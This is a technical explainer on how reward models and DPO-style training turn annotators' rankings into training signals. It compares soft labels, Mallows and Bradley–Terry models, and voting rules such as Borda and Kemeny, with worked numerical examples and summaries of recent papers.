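Unlike a consensus ranking, a reward model can score a new answer because it works from features of the text. It turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and learns how embeddings relate to preferences. A comparison between answers to one prompt therefore also changes the scores of similar answers to other prompts.

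This also allows it to learn from very few comparisons per answer. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with public leaderboards, where people compare answers from competing language models. One leaderboard ranked 130 models using 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, each answer often appears in only one comparison, far too few to estimate a separate score for each answer. Sun and colleagues prove that a network's predicted preferences still approach the true ones as data accumulate, if the true score depends smoothly on the embedding. Their proof covers new pairs of the same kind as the training pairs. The third step of RLHF deliberately changes the answers, so the guarantee may no longer apply.

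The ranking model has a further problem when only one person ranks the answers to each prompt. With a uniform prior, the most probable consensus is that person's ranking. The data also contain no information about the agreement parameter α. Whatever its value, averaging over all possible consensus rankings gives the observed ranking of n answers a probability of 1/n!, so the posterior for α is the same as the prior. To estimate agreement, OpenAI would have needed several annotators for at least some prompts.

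### Soft labels from the three-item example

When several people have judged the same answers, the Mallows posterior could supply training targets for a reward model. Suppose A, B and C are answers to one prompt, and three annotators have said A ≻ B, B ≻ C and A ≻ C. As before, each reversed pair halves a ranking's probability.

Ordinary training uses a hard label, which treats A ≻ B as certain. If g is the score of A minus the score of B, the loss is −log σ(g). The loss keeps falling as g grows, so training on this label pushes the scores apart without limit. In practice, the network's other training data and the short training time keep the gap from growing too large.

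A soft label p treats A as preferred with probability p, and the loss becomes

−p · log σ(g) − (1 − p) · log σ(−g)

This is lowest when σ(g) = p, so the best gap is log(p/(1 − p)).

| Target for A ≻ B | Value of p | Best score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | No finite value |
| Probability that the consensus puts A before B | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Probability that a new annotator prefers A | 0.58 | 0.31 |

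The right target is 0.58, because the Bradley–Terry formula predicts what an annotator will answer. 0.69 measures certainty about the consensus order. Training towards 0.69 would widen the gap between A and B without limit as more judgements supported ABC, even though a third of annotators would still prefer B. A theorem by Pukdee and colleagues supports using 0.58, since it shows that training with this loss moves the model's prediction towards the probability that people prefer A when they compare the two answers.

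The exact target depends heavily on α, and three answers give little information about its value. The gap would be 0.01 if each reversed pair reduced a ranking's probability by a tenth, and 1.70 if each reduced it by nine tenths. A developer would therefore have to estimate α from prompts that many people had judged.

This calculation is only an illustration and doesn't show whether such targets would produce a better language model. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* already trains on a simpler soft label, the fraction of annotators who prefer each answer, instead of reducing their votes to one hard label. But the method also adds variances and coarse labels, so its overall performance doesn't isolate the effect of soft labels.

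If two of three annotators prefer A, using that fraction as the target gives a gap of log 2, or about 0.7, while a majority vote gives a hard label and no finite gap. Training on the three votes separately has the same effect as using the fraction, because the loss sums over votes. With one annotator, the fraction is always 0 or 1, so the target is still a hard label. The Mallows target can be less extreme because it also depends on the other comparisons and on the prior for α.

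If the objective contained only the score and the penalty, the ideal language model would multiply the original odds of answer A against answer B by exp(g/β). With g = 0.31 and β = 0.02, that is a factor of several million, so a soft label of 0.58 would not make the model give answer A 58% of the time. Training may not reach this ideal, but with such a small penalty, even a slight lead can decide the outcome. This is one reason why the voting rule implicit in the loss matters. It also lends some support to Sun and colleagues, who argue that a reward model mainly needs to put answers in the right order.

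### More pairs from each judgement

The transitive closure roughly doubled the number of preferences in the beach data. Hwang, Lee and colleagues, in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), apply the same idea to training robots, using short clips of a robot's movements as the items. In ordinary training, people compare a fresh pair of clips each time, so N judgements require 2N clips and yield N preferences. Hwang and colleagues reuse a clip from earlier comparisons each time, so they need only N + 1 clips and can infer further preferences.

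They tried two ways of choosing the clip to reuse. Suppose that four clips arrive with true values 2, 5, 1 and 8.

- In sequential comparison, each new clip meets the previous one. The person judges 2 against 5, 5 against 1, and 1 against 8. No further preference follows from these answers.
- In root comparison, each new clip meets the best so far. The person judges 2 against 5, 5 against 1, and 5 against 8. Since 8 beats 5, it must also beat 2 and 1, so three judgements yield five pairs.

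With clips in random order and many judgements, sequential comparison yields an average of 1.39 pairs per judgement, and the average for root comparison approaches two. For example, 100 judgements with root comparison yield about 192 pairs.

In simulated tasks, compared with ordinary pairs, root comparison raised the average reward for walking and running robots by 29% and the success rate at tasks such as opening doors by 25%. Sequential comparison raised them by 10.3% and 1.2%. The simulated judges always answered according to the true reward, so every inferred pair was correct.

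The researchers also ran tests with 35 people. Five of them trained a simulated running robot from scratch with 200 judgements, and root comparison improved the reward by 47.7%. Participants rated their satisfaction at 3.9 out of 5 for root comparison and 2.2 for ordinary pairs, and found it convenient to compare each clip with their favourite. These results suggest that the method can work despite some human error, though five people are a small sample.

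*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds fully ranked lists. Its lists had about nine distinct levels on average, compared with fewer than three for Hwang and colleagues' method, and it achieved better results with robots.

Inferred pairs gave the Mallows model no new evidence in the beach analysis, but each one is another training example for a reward model. If someone wrongly says that 8 beats 5, the computer generates two more examples from that answer, which may also be wrong.

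The inference is also safe only within one person's judgements. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) combined three simulated groups, each with consistent preferences, and the combined preferences were circular. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that researchers have found circular preferences in the judgements of both people and language models. The method would not have helped InstructGPT, because its annotators' rankings already contained every pair.

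### Learning which annotators to trust

A reward model can keep track of who said what without using latent rankings. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each annotator k a trust value t_k and set

P(annotator k says A ≻ B) = σ(t_k · (r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 1 point higher than answer B, an annotator with a trust value of 1 prefers A with probability 0.73. This probability falls to 0.5 at a trust value of 0 and to 0.27 at −1. Training estimates the scores and the trust values together. It gives little weight to annotators who choose at random and reverses the judgements of those who are consistently wrong.

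Like the model of mistaken listeners, the formula has two mirror-image solutions, because reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves the probabilities unchanged. To reach the right solution, Hosseini and colleagues assume that most annotators are reliable. They start with all scores at zero and all trust values equal, so the majority determines which way the scores first move.

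Tests of the method used simulated annotators. With three reliable annotators and one opposed annotator, who always favoured the worse option, the scores pointed in the right direction in all 200 runs, but with one reliable and three opposed they pointed in the wrong direction in every run. Starting from large random scores reduced the success rate with three reliable annotators and one opposed to 36%. In tests with ten annotators, covering all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and opposed ones, the method succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered opposed ones.

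Hosseini and colleagues then used the method to train simulated robots on four tasks. When one of four annotators gave reversed answers, it did better than a standard method that treats all annotators as equally reliable. No two annotators judged the same pair, so the method could in principle suit data like InstructGPT's, where most comparisons have a single judge. They did not test it on language models, but they list similar methods for language models. One of these, RE-PO, estimates how reliable each annotator is and how likely each label is to be correct.

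A negative trust value is appropriate for someone who misunderstood the instructions, but the formula cannot distinguish that person from someone who understood them and has the opposite taste. In the sound experiment, two of the three groups of listeners had rankings that were nearly the reverse of each other. If one of these groups had outnumbered the other, this method would have counted the smaller group's preferences as evidence for the larger group's taste. A mixture of Mallows models would instead give the smaller group its own consensus ranking.

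### When the Bradley–Terry model is false

Even without opposed groups, there may be no scores that reproduce people's preferences. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then finds the closest Bradley–Terry fit, meaning the one that minimizes the average of D(p ‖ p̂), where p is the true probability that A beats B and p̂ is the model's prediction. D is the measure of difference used earlier to choose informative questions. The average gives more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data.

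In a Mallows model with consensus ABC, for example, annotators might prefer A to B two thirds of the time, B to C two thirds of the time, and A to C 76% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain, so the first two figures imply odds of 2 × 2 = 4 for A over C, or 80%, and no scores can match all three figures. If every pair appears equally often, the closest fit predicts 65%, 65% and 78%. If nobody compares A with C, the model fits the other two pairs exactly and predicts 80% for A over C. The order is correct in both cases, but the predicted probabilities depend on which pairs the developer collected.

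Circular preferences cause more serious problems. The academic adviser described earlier chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, the closest fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either answer being chosen in any pair. If the data contain few comparisons of C with A, the fit puts A first and C last, an order that comes from which pairs were compared most often.

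Pukdee and colleagues tested their theorem on simulated data. With about 131,000 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model was true and 6.6 when it was false. The scores approached the same target in both cases, so the remaining error came mostly from the model's form and would not be removed by more data. They also showed that the model holds if the preferred and rejected answers are generated independently for each prompt. Creating the preferred answer by editing the rejected one breaks this condition.

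A reward model that fits its training pairs well may still be less accurate on other prompts. For each of four public datasets, Pukdee and colleagues trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs. They then tested all four models on one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions. The model trained on UltraFeedback got 82% of the test pairs right, compared with 78% for the model trained on a second dataset and 74% and 75% for the models trained on two safety-focused datasets.

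The researchers attribute the differences to the size of the score gaps and to how well the training comparisons cover the differences between answers that matter in the test. The two safety datasets had fairly large gaps but poor coverage. However, another reward model supplied the correct answers for the test, so the percentages measure agreement with that model and only indirectly with people.

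## Which answer wins when five annotators disagree

A reward model has to score one answer highest even when annotators disagree about which is best. Suppose a prompt has three answers, and three annotators rank them A, B, C while two rank them B, C, A. Three of the five prefer A to both B and C, and all five prefer B to C. Given these rankings, some of the methods described so far put A first and others put B first.

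An answer that beats every other answer by majority vote, as A does here, is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who studied such votes. Some sets of rankings have no Condorcet winner. If one of the three annotators who ranked the answers A, B, C had ranked them C, A, B instead, majorities would prefer A to B (3 to 2), B to C (4 to 1) and C to A (3 to 2). This is a majority cycle, and it arises even though every annotator has a consistent ranking.

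### The winner under each distance

With a uniform prior, the MAP ranking again has the smallest total distance to the annotators' rankings. In each sum below, the first product covers the three annotators who ranked the answers A, B, C, and the second covers the other two.

| Candidate | Kendall | Footrule | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 3×0 + 2×2 = **4** | 3×0 + 2×4 = **8** | 3×0 + 2×6 = 12 |
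| BAC | 3×1 + 2×1 = 5 | 3×2 + 2×2 = 10 | 3×2 + 2×2 = **10** |
| BCA | 3×2 + 2×0 = 6 | 3×4 + 2×0 = 12 | 3×6 + 2×0 = 18 |
| ACB | 3×1 + 2×3 = 9 | 3×2 + 2×4 = 14 | 3×2 + 2×8 = 22 |
| CAB | 3×2 + 2×2 = 10 | 3×4 + 2×4 = 20 | 3×6 + 2×6 = 30 |
| CBA | 3×3 + 2×1 = 11 | 3×4 + 2×2 = 16 | 3×8 + 2×2 = 28 |

The consensus ranking puts A first under Kendall distance and the footrule, but B first under Spearman distance. The two dissenting annotators rank A two places lower than ABC does, and Spearman distance squares that gap.

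The Kemeny rule, a voting rule, selects the ranking with the smallest total Kendall distance. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*, note that this is also the maximum-likelihood ranking under the Mallows model with Kendall distance, whatever the value of α. The Kemeny rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one, but finding its ranking is NP-hard, so it can be impractical with many items.

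Spearman distance leads to the Borda count, as Crispino, Mollica and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and accurate inference for mixtures of Mallows models with Spearman distance*, explain. If r̄_i is the mean rank of item i, the total distance from N rankings to the consensus ρ is

2N · [n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6 − Σ_i ρ_i · r̄_i]

Only the last sum depends on ρ. It is largest when the items with the largest mean ranks get the largest ranks in ρ, so the best consensus simply sorts the items by mean rank. In the example, the mean ranks are

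- A: (3×1 + 2×3)/5 = 1.8
- B: (3×2 + 2×1)/5 = 1.6
- C: (3×3 + 2×2)/5 = 2.6

The order is therefore B, A, C. The sum for this order is 2×1.8 + 1×1.6 + 3×2.6 = 13, and the total distance is 2 × 5 × (14 − 13) = 10, as in the table. The Borda count is usually stated in points. An item gets one point each time an annotator ranks another item below it, so B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2.

Choosing between Kendall and Spearman distance therefore means choosing between the Kemeny rule and the Borda count. A probability model alone is a weak reason to prefer a rule. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer, 2012) showed that every voting rule is a maximum-likelihood estimate under some model of noisy votes if the votes may depend on one another, but that only some of the common rules are if the votes must be independent.

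### Learning the distance from data

Alimohammadi and Asgari (2025), in *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, estimate the distance instead of choosing it in advance. They raise each rank difference to a power k and add the results, so k = 1 gives the footrule and k = 2 gives Spearman distance. In the five-annotator example, the total distance is 2 × (2^k + 2) for ABC and 10 for BAC. These are equal when 2^k = 3, so A wins if k is below about 1.585 and B wins if it is above.

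For ten items, the estimated k was 0.44 for experts' rankings of college football teams, 1.10 for basketball teams and 0.76 for the sushi survey. Any of these values would make A the winner. But the estimate for the same subject can change with the number of items. With 100 teams, k fell to about 0.003 for football and 0.002 for basketball. At values this low, the distance is little more than a count of the items that are out of place.

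The learned distance predicted held-out rankings better than Kendall distance did, though sometimes only slightly. The share of pairs in the correct order rose from 56.4% to 59.9% for basketball, from 52.6% to 53.5% for football and from 51.1% to 51.6% for sushi.

Alimohammadi and Asgari always find the consensus with the footrule and only then estimate k, so the estimate has no effect on which item wins. They justify this with a proof that any positive k leads to the true consensus, given enough rankings from the model. For ten items, their bound on the probability of error falls below 5% only after about 540,000 rankings, though far fewer may be enough in practice. With five annotators, the choice of k still matters, and the proof doesn't apply if the annotators' rankings don't scatter around a single consensus.

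### How close the contest is

The posterior shows how narrow A's lead is, which the Kemeny ranking alone does not. With Kendall distance, and with each reversed pair halving a ranking's probability, the posterior probability is 0.55 for ABC, 0.28 for BAC and 0.14 for BCA. Adding up the probabilities of the rankings that start with each answer gives A a 0.57 probability of being first in the consensus and B 0.42.

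The answer most likely to be first can change if annotators follow the consensus less closely. If each reversed pair reduces a ranking's probability by only a tenth, ABC is still the most probable ranking, at 0.23, but B is first with probability 0.40 and A with probability 0.37, because BAC and BCA are both fairly probable. The MAP ranking therefore starts with A, while the cumulative-probability consensus that Vitelli and colleagues use starts with B. The most likely first answer switches from A to B at α = 1.15, where each reversed pair multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.68.

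Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved that choosing the answer most likely to be first can reject an answer that more than half of the voters rank first. Their proof covers only multipliers above 0.71, but the five-annotator example shows that the same thing can happen at 0.69.

The posterior cannot determine which distance to use. With the best-fitting α for each distance, the Kendall model gives A a 0.62 probability of being first, while the Spearman model gives B a 0.65 probability. More data of the same kind would not resolve the conflict. If 300 annotators ranked A, B, C and 200 ranked B, C, A, each model would give its own winner a probability of almost 1.

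Such a lasting conflict is a sign that the single-consensus model is wrong. Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved that if rankings come from a Mallows model with Kendall distance, the Kemeny winner and the answer most likely to be first are the same with enough rankings. Alimohammadi and Asgari proved similar agreement between different values of k. But under a Mallows model centred on ABC, BAC should be more common than BCA, and none of the 500 annotators holds BAC. Two groups with separate consensus rankings would fit these annotators much better.

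### Reward-model training as a Borda count

Under ordinary reward-model training, B wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that treats language-model training as a form of voting, and gives a proof that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda scores under idealized conditions. The true share of people who prefer each answer must be known for every pair, and the model must be free to give each answer any score. An answer's Borda score is then its probability of beating an answer drawn at random from those being compared.

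The proof uses a property of the best-fitting scores. If every pair is equally common in the data, each answer's predicted win rates have the same sum as its actual win rates. In the example, the best-fitting scores are 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C.

| Answer | Actual win rates | Predicted win rates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 over B + 0.60 over C = 1.20 | 0.42 + 0.78 = 1.20 |
| B | 0.40 over A + 1.00 over C = 1.40 | 0.58 + 0.82 = 1.40 |
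| C | 0.40 over A + 0.00 over B = 0.40 | 0.22 + 0.18 = 0.40 |

Raising an answer's score raises all its predicted win rates, so the answer with the highest total win rate must have the highest score. The fitted model predicts that only 42% of annotators prefer A to B, although 60% do. Reinforcement learning with a small penalty could greatly amplify this error.

B wins only because C is an option. Without C, A would beat B by three votes to two, although nobody's opinion of A and B would have changed. Arrow's theorem shows that no reasonable rule avoids this problem in every case. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) proves that, with three or more alternatives, a rule that always respects unanimous preferences and orders each pair based only on how voters rank that pair must copy one voter's ranking. The Kemeny rule can also change its order of two answers when a third is added, but it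 keeps a Condorcet winner first when other answers are removed.

Paraphrases can also affect which answer wins. Suppose the language model writes four versions of B that annotators like equally well, so that each version wins half of its comparisons with the others. A's win rates add up to 5 × 0.6 = 3.0, while each version of B totals 0.4 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.9, so A comes first. Halpern and colleagues regard this as a natural problem for reward models because language models often produce many versions of one answer. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but it requires choosing how to measure similarity.

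Real reward models also cannot score each answer independently, because the same network scores all answers. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this restriction can lead a model to rank two answers against the annotators' unanimous preference. The reward model in the proof is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. If most comparisons push the weights in one direction, the best overall fit may put C above B even though every annotator prefers B. Borda therefore describes an idealized form of reward-model training, and real training can do worse.

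### One label per comparison

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove a result in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that seems to favour A. They assume that exactly one annotator judges each pair of answers, as in most of the InstructGPT data. Under this assumption, if one answer beats every other in the labels, the reward model gives it the highest score. They suggest this explains why RLHF works well in practice.

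The two results are compatible, because the training ranks answers by their total win rates in both. With a single label per pair, every win rate is 0 or 1, so an answer's total is the number of answers it beats. An answer that beats all the others must have the highest total. But "majority" in this result means one person's vote, so the winner among the recorded labels may not be the answer that most people prefer.

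Suppose each pair in the example goes to one of the five annotators, chosen at random and independently of the other pairs.

- A beats both other answers with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.
- B beats both with probability 0.4 × 1 = 0.40.
- The labels form a cycle with probability 0.6 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the best fit gives all three answers the same score.

The training would therefore find the true Condorcet winner only 36% of the time. If one random annotator ranked all three answers, as in OpenAI's data, A would come first 60% of the time.

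These figures are for one prompt in isolation. If many prompts have answers resembling A, B and C, a network that scores similar answers alike will combine the single labels into win rates close to 60%, 60% and 100%, so B comes first again. This is an inference from the two theorems, and neither group tests it, but it suggests that we can learn little from the one-label result about a network that generalizes across prompts.

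Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority rule largely incidental. They recommend that when several people judge each pair, their votes be replaced with one label for the majority's choice. In the example, the labels would be A ≻ B, A ≻ C and B ≻ C, which puts A first. This method follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority votes they win. It treats a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote, so it discards the size of the majority, which soft labels preserve. Whether developers merge the votes before training can therefore decide which answer wins. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems already use majority labels.

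### Training without a single score

Other methods, such as maximal lotteries, don't reduce preferences to one score per answer. A maximal lottery assigns each answer a probability of being given, chosen so that no other set of probabilities would beat it on average in a vote. If there is a Condorcet winner, that answer gets all the probability, so in the original example the lottery always gives A. When one annotator switches to C, A, B, the majorities form a cycle, and the lottery gives A with probability 0.6 and B and C with probability 0.2 each. C gets as much probability as B, even though four of the five annotators prefer B to C, because C is the only answer that beats A.

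Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to whole language models. Developers train a model to produce answers that people prefer to those of any rival model, usually by having it compete against versions of itself. Halpern and colleagues report a bound on how many times higher average satisfaction could have been with the best possible answers. Let η measure how sharply annotators' choices respond to differences in satisfaction. When η is large, this ratio is at most about η/2 for Nash learning, and no method can guarantee a lower ratio from one comparison per annotator. For ordinary reward learning without a penalty, the worst-case ratio is at least about η. These worst-case results don't show which method does better on typical data.

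*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) proposes a random walk between answers. From the current answer x, the walk moves to answer y with probability proportional to y's original probability times exp(U(x, y)), where U is larger the more people prefer y to x. The share of time the walk spends at each answer becomes the probability of giving that answer.

Suppose the three answers start out equally likely and U is the share of annotators who prefer y, minus one half. The walk spends 37% of its time at B and 36% at A. If U is ten times as large, it spends 56% at A and 32% at B. The scale of U therefore determines whether the method favours the Borda winner or the Condorcet winner. Koriyama and Liang prove that when preferences are nearly free of cycles and similar effects, their method, Nash learning and ordinary RLHF give nearly the same result.

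A model could also reproduce the disagreement. Xiao and colleagues suggest that if five people split three to two between two answers, the model should give the first 60% of the time and the second 40%, so that the minority is not ignored. With more than two answers, this is often impossible. In the example, A and C would need probabilities in the ratio 3 to 2, but C could never appear because everyone prefers B to it. Xiao and colleagues prove that matching probabilities exist only if the Bradley–Terry model describes the preferences exactly.

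### Broad acceptance or majority support

Two of the five annotators rank A last, and none ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours compromise answers like B over ones that divide people. This seems attractive for a system that serves the whole public. Critics reply that the Borda count rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

The case for A is that most annotators would vote to replace B with it. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* illustrates the choice with a stylized US presidential election. Of every 100 voters, 51 prefer Gore to Bush, and Gore also beats the other two candidates. But 98 voters rank Bush first or second, while 49 rank Gore third, so the Borda count gives Bush 246 points and Gore 200. Supporters of majority rule would object that 51 voters lost to 49, and defenders of Borda would answer that nearly everyone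 found Bush acceptable.

Part of the dispute is about how strongly people feel, which rankings don't record. Suppose satisfaction runs from 0 to 1. If the three A supporters rate A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other two rate B at 1 and A at 0, the averages are 0.94 for B and 0.60 for A. If the A supporters rate B at only 0.1 and the other two rate A at 0.9, the averages are 0.96 for A and 0.46 for B. Both cases fit the same five rankings. The Borda count in effect treats a gap of two places as a stronger preference than a gap of one, but the gap may be larger only because C was on the list.

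Asking each annotator for a second comparison can help. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per annotator, but not one, reveal enough about the mix of preferences in a population to pursue many different goals, including ones that favour broad approval. Even with that information, someone has to decide whether a large benefit to three people outweighs a large loss to two.

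The case for training towards a single consensus depends on whether annotators disagree through error or taste. If they are judging a fact, such as which of two summaries is more accurate, combining their judgements reduces error. Five independent annotators who are each right two thirds of the time reach a correct majority 79% of the time, and Condorcet proved that this figure approaches 100% as more such annotators vote. For factual judgements, it makes sense to choose the distance that best describes people's mistakes.

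If the annotators have different values or tastes, the minority is not mistaken, and a distance that fits the data well is no reason to overrule it. A developer could then show several answers, train separate models for different groups or adapt the model to each user, although Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can reinforce people's existing views. Some choices still need one policy for everyone, such as whether to refuse a dangerous request. A developer could then compute the winner under several rules and use the posterior to see how close each contest is. If A and B win under different rules, as they do here, the developer has to choose a rule and justify it on grounds other than fit.

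## Weighting training examples by how far people agree

Majority labels don't show how divided annotators were over each prompt. In *MallowsPO*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) try to account for this by giving each prompt its own Mallows agreement parameter. They expect people to agree more about "1 + 1 = ?" than about the best American city to live in.

### Training without a reward model

MallowsPO modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from the objective of RLHF: a high reward, minus a penalty of strength β for departing from a reference model. Write r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x, and π_ref for the reference model's probabilities. The ideal trained model then has the probabilities

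π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / C(x)

where C(x) makes them add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log C(x)

C(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and C(x) cancels because both answers belong to the same prompt. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

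loss = −log σ(m), where m = β · log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

The margin m starts at 0, where the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer four times as likely and the rejected one half as likely, m rises to 0.1 × log 8 = 0.21 and the loss falls to 0.59.

DPO scales each comparison's gradient by σ(−m), where m is the margin. This weight is 0.5 at the start of training, larger if the model has the pair in the wrong order, and smaller once it has learned the preference. It therefore depends on what the model has learned, not on how far people agree.

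### A dispersion for each prompt

Chen and colleagues write the Mallows probability of a ranking as proportional to φ^distance. In the notation used so far, φ = exp(−α/n), so a dispersion φ near 0 means close agreement and φ = 1 means that all rankings are equally likely. They give each prompt x its own dispersion φ(x) and change the DPO loss in three steps:

1. For Spearman distance, they set P(A ≻ B) = σ(−2 log φ(x) · s), where s is the number of places by which A is ahead of B in the consensus.
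2. They define an answer's reward as minus its consensus rank, so s is a difference between two rewards.
3. They replace that difference with the DPO margin m.

The new loss is

loss = −log σ(w(x) · m), where w(x) = −2 log φ(x)

With w(x) = 1 for every prompt, this is ordinary DPO.

The formula in the first step comes from Mallows's original scheme of repeated pairwise comparisons, and gives the chances before inconsistent attempts are discarded. With three answers and φ = 1/2, the formula gives 0.80 for neighbours and 0.94 for answers two places apart, whereas the Mallows model itself gives 0.82 and 0.98.

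A second variant uses Kendall distance and the exact probability for a lead of s places:

P(A ≻ B) = (s + 1)/(1 − φ^(s+1)) − s/(1 − φ^s)

With φ = 1/2, this gives the probabilities 2/3 and 16/21 from the earlier three-item example. But a margin, unlike a difference in ranks, can take any value, and at φ = 1/2 the probability jumps from 0.44 to 0.56 as the margin passes zero. Chen and colleagues therefore propose smooth approximations. One of them, σ(−m · log φ), reduces the Kendall variant to the Spearman variant with half the weight.

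Chen and colleagues keep only the agreement parameter and the choice of distance from the Bayesian Mallows model. They avoid finding the consensus ranking, which is hard to compute, and use the margins in place of differences in rank. The Spearman variant is thus a Bradley–Terry model with a separate scale for each prompt. Training produces one language model and no posterior over consensus rankings, so it doesn't show how certain any order is. The loss doesn't depend on who made each comparison, so the method has no latent rankings for annotators and needs no sampler. If all comparisons for a prompt have the same weight, that weight rescales the fitted scores without reordering them, so the earlier argument that Bradley–Terry training favours the Borda winner still applies.

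### Two prompts with different weights

One prompt that Chen and colleagues print asks which city the Summer Palace is in, and another asks for some cool ocean activities. Suppose the first has φ = 0.47 and the second has φ = 0.78, so their weights are 1.5 and 0.5. The force on the margin m is now w · σ(−w · m), where w is the prompt's weight.

| Margin m | City question (w = 1.5) | Ordinary DPO (w = 1) | Ocean question (w = 0.5) |
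|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

At the start, a comparison on the city question pushes three times as hard as one on the ocean question. This matches Chen and colleagues' description of the factor as reducing the weight of pairs people disagree on. But the two push equally hard at a margin of 1.39, and beyond that the ocean comparison pushes harder.

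Giving a prompt less weight can therefore make the model follow its majority more strongly. Suppose that ten people judged each pair, splitting nine to one on the city question and six to four on the ocean question. The target margins under ordinary DPO would be 2.20 and 0.41. The weighted loss lowers the city margin to 1.46 and raises the ocean margin to 0.81. This is consistent with the Mallows model, in which a 60% majority implies a larger gap in the consensus when people scatter widely than when they scatter little. Chen and colleagues prove an equivalent result, that the factor acts like a penalty of strength w(x) · β, which keeps the model closest to the reference on the prompts with most agreement.

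With one label per pair, no finite margin is ideal, and the weights mainly affect which preferences the model learns first and how far it has moved when training stops.

### Entropy in place of repeated judgements

Comparisons alone are usually not enough to estimate the dispersion. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that doubling both the reward gap and the noise for a prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. They prove that a single comparison cannot determine a prompt's noise scale, even if annotators also report how strongly they prefer an answer. Preference datasets often have only one comparison per prompt.

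Chen and colleagues instead use the language model's predictions. At each point in an answer, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The entropy of these probabilities is 0 if one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum if all tokens are equally likely. They average the entropy over the preferred and rejected answers, divide it by the maximum to get h, and take −log h. They then rescale these values so that the average weight in the dataset is 1. If h is 1/8 for the city question and 1/2 for the ocean question, −log h is 2.08 and 0.69. In a dataset with only these two prompts, the weights would be 1.5 and 0.5.

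In a test on rankings drawn from a Mallows model with a known dispersion, the estimate followed the true value. The test measured the entropy of which items came first and last in the simulated rankings, so it supports using the entropy of people's choices. It doesn't show that a language model's uncertainty about the next token measures the same thing.

There is good reason to doubt that entropy measures how far people agree. A list of ocean activities can begin in hundreds of ways, so entropy is high, yet people may agree entirely that one list is better than another. Conversely, a model may predict a refusal with near certainty when people disagree about whether it should refuse. The prompts that Chen and colleagues list as having low dispersion include factual questions, an instruction to capitalize a response and a thank-you message, while those with high dispersion ask for ideas, advice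 or explanations. The estimate seems to separate closed requests from open ones, which is only loosely related to whether people agree about a given pair of answers.

Research on real disagreement supports this doubt. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets with several annotators per pair and found opposed preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples of these pairs, answer length contributed to 38% and 44% of the disagreements, respectively, making it the most common cause in both datasets. In one example, two answers to the question of whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift are 356 and 53 words long. The disagreement there depends on the answers as well as the prompt.

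Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap between a reward model's scores identifies disputed pairs. They measured the probability that a model rates a disputed pair as more disputed than an agreed one. Guessing would give 0.5. Standard reward models achieved between 0.40 and 0.49. Models that learned a distribution of rewards from all the annotators' labels reached up to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Disagreement is therefore difficult to predict even for models trained on data that includes it.

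Other evidence is mixed. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models on texts that people had sorted into categories. On texts where people disagreed, the models disagreed with each other substantially more, and most also changed their own answers more when the prompt was reworded. Model uncertainty can therefore contain some information about human disagreement, but these measures use the models' final judgements, not token entropy. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) tested 11 indicators of difficulty with 29 models and found that models' assessments can differ from people's.

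A direct test would compute Chen and colleagues' weights for MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and compare them with the votes. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) describes a suitable measure, the correlation between model uncertainty and human uncertainty. Chen and colleagues do not report this comparison, so their weights are best treated as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

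### Results against ordinary DPO

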